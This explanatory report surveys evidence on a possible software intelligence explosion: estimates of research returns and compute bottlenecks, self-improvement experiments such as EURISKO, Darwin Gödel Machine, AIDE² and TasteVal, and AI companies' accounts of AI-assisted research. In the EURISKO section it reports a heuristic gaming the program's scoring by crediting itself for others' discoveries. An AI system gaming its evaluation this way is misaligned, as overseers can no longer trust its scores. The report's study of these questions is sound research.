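Some of the missing quantities would be easier to measure than intelligence. Trammell suggests setting larger and larger groups of AI agents to work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training, which companies can measure in calendar time.

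## Estimates of how research effort and computing power drive AI progress

Whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone, on a fixed supply of chips, depends mainly on two quantities that economists have tried to estimate from past data. The first is the returns to research, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion becomes possible when this number is about 1, and most estimates are close to 1 or a little above it. The second is how well extra thinking can replace extra compute for experiments. The main study of this question has opposite results depending on whether it counts raw compute or experiments at the scale of the largest models.

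### Why the threshold for returns is 1

If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the returns are 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes about 71% as long and progress speeds up. If the returns are 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long and progress slows. If the returns are exactly 1, the work and the workforce both double each time, so progress stays steady.

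The letter *r* means different things in the original papers. Ord uses it for the exponent on A in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β, whereas most economists writing about AI software use it for the returns, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both pass 1 when λ equals β, but if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.25 and the returns are 1.5. In the main paper on compute bottlenecks, *r* is the rental price of chips.

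### Estimates of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then published a more detailed simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), but wrote that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Both papers drew heavily on 2024 work by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who estimated the returns to research effort in computer chess at 0.83. Progress in chess is unusually well recorded, because the programs' Elo ratings give figures for many dates instead of a single average. Chess is also the only field with a central estimate below 1, although a chess program is a much narrower product than a language model.

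The highest central estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They then compared its growth with the average rate at which software in each field had become more efficient. Ho and Whitfill doubt both measures. Counting language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of language models inspired by computer vision research. And because they had only an average rate of improvement, they had to assume steady progress.

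They also estimated the returns using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the estimated returns are just below 1. Including universities, where both inputs probably grew more slowly, would raise the estimate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a similar calculation for the leading AI companies. They treated software efficiency, staff and compute as all roughly tripling each year, which gives returns of 1.

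Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that in the usual model, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli separated two kinds of progress. AI has to become more efficient, or there will be too few AI researchers. It also has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will slow down the rest. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 on the share of tasks but only 1.07 on efficiency, and both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli points out that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

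| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | rates of software progress and research growth | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language-processing papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
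| Cunningham and colleagues | AI companies' staff and compute | 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | efficiency gains and AI companies' staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The agreement around 1 is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share data. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Tadepalli uses the same estimate as one of four sources.

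Small differences near the threshold can reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining, measuring AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the returns are 1, research effort has to double every 4.5 points, or rise about 15% a point, for progress to sustain itself. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, probably an overestimate, over a period in which scores rose 16 points. That is a doubling every eight points, or 9% a point, so they concluded that the feedback was still too weak, though it seemed to be strengthening. But if the returns are 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, a doubling every 8.5 points is enough, and the same survey result would put AI just past the threshold.

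In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast an explosion might be. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaging the three fields gave them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times faster than today.

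This λ is suspiciously high because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes longer, about 23 months. That would still be extremely fast, but both figures assume that the AI researchers never run short of compute for experiments.

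### Whether thinking can replace compute

A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no new chips might still progress quickly if the researchers could design their experiments more carefully. Otherwise, they would spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, more research effort can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits the pace of progress, and when it is 0, extra research effort adds nothing without extra compute.

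Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024, giving only 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. The more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more it should respond to this change by buying more compute per employee.

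The data involved a lot of guesswork. Headcounts from the business database PitchBook didn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu used chip rental prices for the cost of compute. To estimate the amount of research compute, they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

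The estimate of σ using raw compute was 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and research effort can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then counted only experiments close in size to the companies' largest models. A company that trains models ten times as large needs ten times as much research compute to run the same number of these experiments. This method gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate changed because models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on research compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead.

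The frontier estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute. If that ratio is always one third, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Nobody outside the companies knows the ratio well even for a single year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, broadly defined.

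The raw-compute estimate is not robust either. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the second falls below the threshold. They also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ. It changed the answer completely, so the frontier version is worth taking seriously despite its poorer data.

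### Ten times as many researchers

Suppose that a company gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more compute. Set both inputs to 1 at the start and give them equal weight. Whitfill and Wu's formula then becomes

research effort = (½ × compute^p + ½ × researchers^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 2.58, p is about 0.61. Ten to the power 0.61 is about 4.1. The average of that and 1 is 2.55, and raising 2.55 to the power 1/0.61 gives 4.6. So ten times as many researchers do 4.6 times as much effective research. If σ is 0, research effort equals the smaller of the two inputs, which stays at 1, so the new researchers add nothing.

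| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considered the mild bottleneck in the row for 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up progress only about 30-fold. That would prevent a runaway explosion, but at the peak, a decade of progress would still take only about four months. This row and the two above it give similar results for a tenfold increase in researchers but very different results for a thousandfold increase, so companies' past hiring is a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers could do.

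Ho and Whitfill analyzed the case where σ is exactly 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight. Extra researchers then count for only a third as much, so the returns must exceed 3 for an explosion with fixed compute. None of the central estimates is near 3, though three of the ranges in the table extend above it.

### Ways around a shortage of compute

Running smaller experiments might ease the bottleneck, since AI researchers already predict some results of large training runs from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that any fixed gain like this leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To change it, the predictions would have to keep improving as AI improved, which is possible if AI researchers are good at finding better methods.

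The same is true of choosing experiments better, which Claude Opus 5.5 already does more efficiently than human experts on a set of AI research tasks called TasteVal. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it makes full-sized training runs more productive to the same extent, so a company still can't run more frontier-sized experiments than before. Chan and colleagues add that AI could use methods that need less compute, or find some improvements by reasoning alone.

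Past software progress may also have depended on growing compute more than the estimates of returns allow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale, such as the transformer, provided a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If only that remainder counted, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. That figure is probably too low. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to huge computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would have more reason to look for methods that didn't depend on that growth.

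In a METR note (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The studies support that uncertainty, because they make a software explosion plausible if thinking can replace compute but unlikely if progress requires a steady supply of frontier-sized experiments.

### Data that would narrow the range

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs together. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% in the fastest fifth did. AI companies could help by publishing how much compute they have used to train models since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.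 Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this last kind of spending.

Properly measuring how well compute and researchers substitute for each other would require experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. More cheaply, it could ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The hardest question to test is whether discoveries from small experiments still work in the largest models, because the test needs enough compute for a frontier training run.

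## Experiments with AI systems that improve AI systems

Most researchers can't afford frontier training runs, but they have been testing smaller versions of the self-improvement loop since the 1980s. In nearly all of these experiments, a program rewrites its own methods or tools while the underlying model or machinery stays the same. The programs improve, sometimes by a lot, but the gains tend to shrink from round to round. There is only a little evidence that an improved program is also better at making the next improvement.

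### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, the first famous self-improving program. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, which explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred rules of thumb, or heuristics. One heuristic was to generalise any concept that had very few examples. AM rediscovered prime numbers and then stopped finding much of interest, because its heuristics suited simple ideas about sets and numbers and it couldn't make new heuristics. Lenat designed EURISKO to fix this. It stored its heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a heuristic could change another heuristic or itself.

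In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO's designs in a national tournament of Traveller, a space-war game in which players design fleets under long and complicated rules. He ran the program night after night and threw out its bad ideas in the mornings. The resulting fleet, mostly slow and heavily armoured ships, won. EURISKO won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat thought he deserved about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

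EURISKO's gains faded partly because most of its changes to heuristics were useless. Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM had depended heavily on its programming language, Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another sensible mathematical idea, but small changes to a heuristic rarely gave another sensible one. EURISKO's scoring was also easy to cheat. One new heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat decided that the program needed far more everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

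### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models propose much better changes than EURISKO did. They are trained on huge amounts of code, so their changes usually run and sometimes help. Most of the recent experiments let a model rewrite its *harness*, the surrounding code that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what it does next.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own harness. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them, so the versions form a growing tree, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. The language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing which version to change stayed fixed. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software bugs that the best version could fix rose from 20% to 50%. The system also beat a variant in which the original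 agent made all the changes, which suggests the improved agents were somewhat better at improving agents.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs rather than rewriting itself. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model then proposes changes, and the best results become the starting points for more changes, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. Some of the programs it has improved help to build AI. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling, circuits for AI chips and the training of language models among AlphaEvolve's uses. DeepMind reported that one of these improvements cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it can benefit from this improvement,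 but a 1% gain that takes months to reach it is far too small to drive an intelligence explosion.

People also do much of the work between runs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), one AlphaEvolve job tried about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers had to design the test environment, run a small trial, work out why the results didn't carry over to new data, and then fix bottlenecks in the larger run.

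Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, automated more of the process. Their system, AIDE², has two agents. The inner agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a machine learning model, within a fixed dollar budget. The outer agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's harness. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises a grade based on data that the inner agent never sees, which makes it harder to cheat the way EURISKO did. The two agents' language models, the tasks, the budget and the outer agent stayed the same.

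In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had spent two years developing. One useful change replaced the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter, so the same money could pay for more attempts. Another kept several approaches going at once instead of always refining the best one so far. However, the starting agent was a deliberately pared-down version of an older product, so it probably had more room for easy improvements than a finished system.

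The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four outside benchmarks, but most of the improvement came by step 47, about halfway through. On programming contests, the average score rose from 1,536 to 1,713 by step 47 and to 1,790 by step 85. On a set of machine learning research tasks, it rose from 15.0% to 19.7% and then to 19.9%. On the other two benchmarks, the agent was no better at step 85 than at step 47.

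### Getting better at improving

An agent can get better at fixing bugs without getting any better at redesigning agents. Good's argument depends on skill at redesigning agents, because only that makes each round of improvement more productive than the last. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction central to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, their November roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement. They point out that a series of increasingly strong agents doesn't show that the process producing them has improved.

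The roadmap recommends testing that process directly. Suppose agent A has produced agent B, which scores ten points higher on a coding test. To find out whether B is also better at improving AI systems, researchers should give A and B copies of the same third system and the same budget, and see which improves it more. They should measure the improvement on new tasks and report the resources used to create B separately. An agent's own score can be a misleading substitute for this test. Liu and colleagues cite a finding from work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, that the highest-scoring agents don't always have the best descendants.

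Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call the ignition test. They had two outer agents, the step-47 version of AIDE² and the engineers' agent, try to improve the step-47 version in three runs each of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent seemed to get there faster, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but with only three runs each, the difference could easily be luck. Although AIDE² had become a better research agent, it may not have become better at making research agents.

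Tan, Sun and colleagues got a more positive result in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026). They let a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, change its training data, its harness and some of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The model also revised the rules for deciding which change to try next. The tests and the rule for accepting changes stayed fixed, and each round of training restarted from the same base model. After one round, the model's average score on four benchmarks had risen by 10.9 points, and its score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software tasks, had risen from 10.3% to 19.5%.

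For the second round, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver raised one copy's average score by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system got better at improving. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the money for revising the improver came from a separate budget, and spending it on more attempts with the original improver might have closed part of the gap.

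Over five rounds, the total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without. The gain per round shrank in both cases, to 1.4 points in the fifth round with revisions and 0.7 without. A better improver slowed this decline on these benchmarks but didn't stop it, so the loop didn't meet Yudkowsky's condition for an explosion.

### Whether every loop levels off

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claimed that every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement had shown modest gains for one or two cycles and then a plateau. The main example was OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose performance stopped rising after a few extra steps of reasoning. This example is a poor test of the hypothesis, because a model that takes more steps to reach one answer isn't building a better successor. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large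 Language Models*, claimed more cautiously that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and added that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on tests made by people.

The part about one or two cycles was wrong when El Louadi wrote it, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had already improved over many rounds. Later results also contradict it, with AIDE² still finding improvements at step 85 and all five rounds of MetaRSI bringing some gain. But the prediction of a plateau has held up fairly well. When Tan and colleagues had six frontier models rewrite their own harnesses, the average gain on a test of command-line tasks fell from 7.3 points in the first round to 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

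Some of that slowdown might be because the six models had less room to improve as their average score rose from 80.0% to 91.3%. But the gains also shrink when measured as the share of remaining failures removed in each round. The failure rate fell from 20.0% to 12.7%, then to 9.9% and 8.7%, so the first round removed about 37% of the remaining failures, the second 22% and the third 12%.

Tan and colleagues expected this. They say a system that learns only from its own work can make better use of what the model already knows but can't add knowledge the model lacks. Further progress requires outside information, such as new data, experimental results or expert advice. An AI that runs its own experiments could get some of that information without human help, so its progress would depend heavily on how well it chooses those experiments.

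### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental research taste. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same one in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt got 40 hours on one high-end chip. The 24 human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same rules with the same coding AI. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

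Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as those best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach some score, a model with that efficiency would need about 17. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

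The models' final scores have improved less dramatically. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress on a task usually slows as a run goes on. If each doubling of compute adds ten points, a model twice as efficient as an expert reaches the expert's final score in half the time but finishes only ten points ahead. TasteVal therefore gives good evidence that AI can save compute on experiments, but weaker evidence that it can get far better results than human experts.

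Saving compute still matters because a compute shortage is one of the main things that could prevent a software explosion. Some of TasteVal's results suggest that thinking can partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. Models are also getting better at predicting how experiments will turn out, which could let them skip those with obvious results. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, its probability that better research taste alone would set off an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on their tasks.

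There are reasons to doubt that assumption. Each task fits on one chip and can be scored clearly and quickly, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to work out for themselves what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. The strongest human experts also measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

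TasteVal also gives people the problem to solve, and choosing problems is a large part of research. Anthropic ran a test closer to choosing problems, in which it showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. It estimates that other human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

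El Louadi also argued that every major new idea in AI had come from people. To look for originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, a few changed a method's structure, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the result isn't evidence that people are more original. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something. Still, AI beat the experts on these tasks without new ideas, and a long intelligence explosion would probably need some.

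### Loops with a fixed model

TasteVal compares successive models, but people built those models with help from AI, so its trend doesn't come from a self-improvement loop. AIDE² and MetaRSI made their own changes, but only within one generation of model. A plateau in such a loop is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a company that ran out of harness improvements could train a better model. The gains before the plateau are equally weak evidence for one. Training a new model takes months and a great deal of compute, and none of these experiments tests whether each new model makes the next one easier to build.

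A better harness might also matter less with a better model. Srikanth and colleagues tried the final AIDE² harness with three models. On programming contests, it helped all three, and with it the cheap Gemini 3 Flash beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 running in the original harness. On machine learning competitions, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. If this is common, companies can't simply multiply the gains from better harnesses by the gains from better models.

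These loops also need an easy way to tell whether a change has helped. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of them, a computer could check the result by running tests or simulations or by reproducing a known finding. Computers can check much of AI research in these ways, but not decisions about which problems are worth solving.

Short experiments are better for comparing improvers because researchers can repeat them more easily. Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are feeding back into further improvements, and that researchers have to measure this feedback over successive development cycles. They could repeat the ignition test with each new generation of models, using far more than three runs. If self-improved agents outperformed their predecessors as improvers by a wider margin each time,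 that would be direct evidence that the feedback was getting stronger.

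## What AI companies have observed in their own research

Only a few companies can observe one generation of frontier models helping to build the next, so their published findings are the most direct evidence on whether Good's loop is speeding up.

Google DeepMind gave the most sober account, reporting in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

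Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that by September, AI was making 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished changes to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts. The cut-off is crude because a change that needed three short instructions and one that took a person a week would both fall in the 88.1%, so the figure shows how often people were involved but not how much time they spent.

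The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reported that AI's share of new code across all of Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026. If progress depended mainly on how much code AI wrote, DeepMind's index should have shown some acceleration by then.

### Kavukcuoglu's different account

On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He meant AI that helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and fix bugs. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

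Both accounts could be true if AI's help only made up for ideas getting harder to find. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though the index rose no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also thinking of the launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without their abilities improving any faster over the year.

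The two accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon, which was one of those four models. The October report deserves more weight because it compares results with an earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an executive's judgement about new products. But neither account has a control group, so nobody knows how fast DeepMind would have progressed without AI.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes much larger changes. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

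Cunningham and colleagues took their fourfold productivity gain from a March poll in which Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Fourfold was the median answer. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which is sensible because Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, it shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

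Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed models the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, the newer model would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were detours.

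In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that works all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

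The figures on results were more modest. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI still judged that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

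OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents were completing without help 46% of research tasks that lasted two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Skill at one part of AI research is therefore weak evidence of skill at another.

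In a LessWrong comment (*Grendel1209's Shortform*), Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out that in OpenAI's charts, researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The commenter took this as a reason to doubt a METR report that AI had made Anthropic's progress close to twice as fast. This is only a weak reason for doubt, because the two companies may work differently and researchers can learn more from the same number of experiments if they choose them better.

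### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research team can write ten changes to its training software a week, review twelve and test fifteen on its chips. Writing is the slowest stage, so the team finishes ten changes a week. Then it gets an AI that writes code eight times as fast:

| Changes a week | Without AI | AI writes the code | AI also doubles review speed |
|---|---|---|---|
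| Written | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Team can review | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Team can test | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Finished | 10 | 12 | 15 |

With human reviewers, the team writes eight times as much code as it did without AI but finishes only 20% more changes, and the backlog grows by 68 changes every week. If review becomes twice as fast, the team finishes 50% more changes than it did without AI. Even instant review wouldn't raise that figure, because the team doesn't have enough chips for testing.

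The team could do better by testing only the 15 most promising of its 80 changes. How much it gained would depend on how well the team or its AI could pick them, a skill that TasteVal measures.

Anthropic has run into the first of these limits. It says human code review has become a bottleneck, and its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. It has begun to automate review as well. When it tested its automated reviewer on past changes, it found the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

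The same thing seems to happen outside AI companies. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimated that AI increases the lines of code people write more than tenfold but has a far smaller effect on how many software releases they publish. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which describes their results, adds that economists haven't published a flood of new papers either.

### METR's studies of developers

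METR has tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up software development. In its first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Between February and June 2025, tasks took about 20% longer with AI, though the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

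METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part, since they might have to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

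METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question (METR, 2026). This gap could arise because people use AI partly for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

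Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the first trial doesn't show that AI slows people down today. It does show that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI helps them, so Anthropic's fourfold figure could be much too high. Epoch AI made an outside estimate that doesn't rely on people's impressions. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to reproduce each change in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By these estimates, a small but growing share of engineers' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This supports the claim that some engineers have become much more productive, though it relies on AI models to judge the time and doesn't measure whether the work made OpenAI's models better.

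### What the companies leave out

The companies decide which of these measurements to release. Investors like to hear that research is accelerating, but a company worried about regulation might prefer to say it isn't. DeepMind's report of no speed-up is more believable than most because it is unflattering, but it could also reassure governments. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and that until then it will balance openness against protecting proprietary information. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, argued for independent evaluation of such claims.

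Outsiders would benefit most from figures on compute and research spending, but these are among the most commercially sensitive. A company can publish a dramatic figure for how much of its code AI writes without revealing those figures.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

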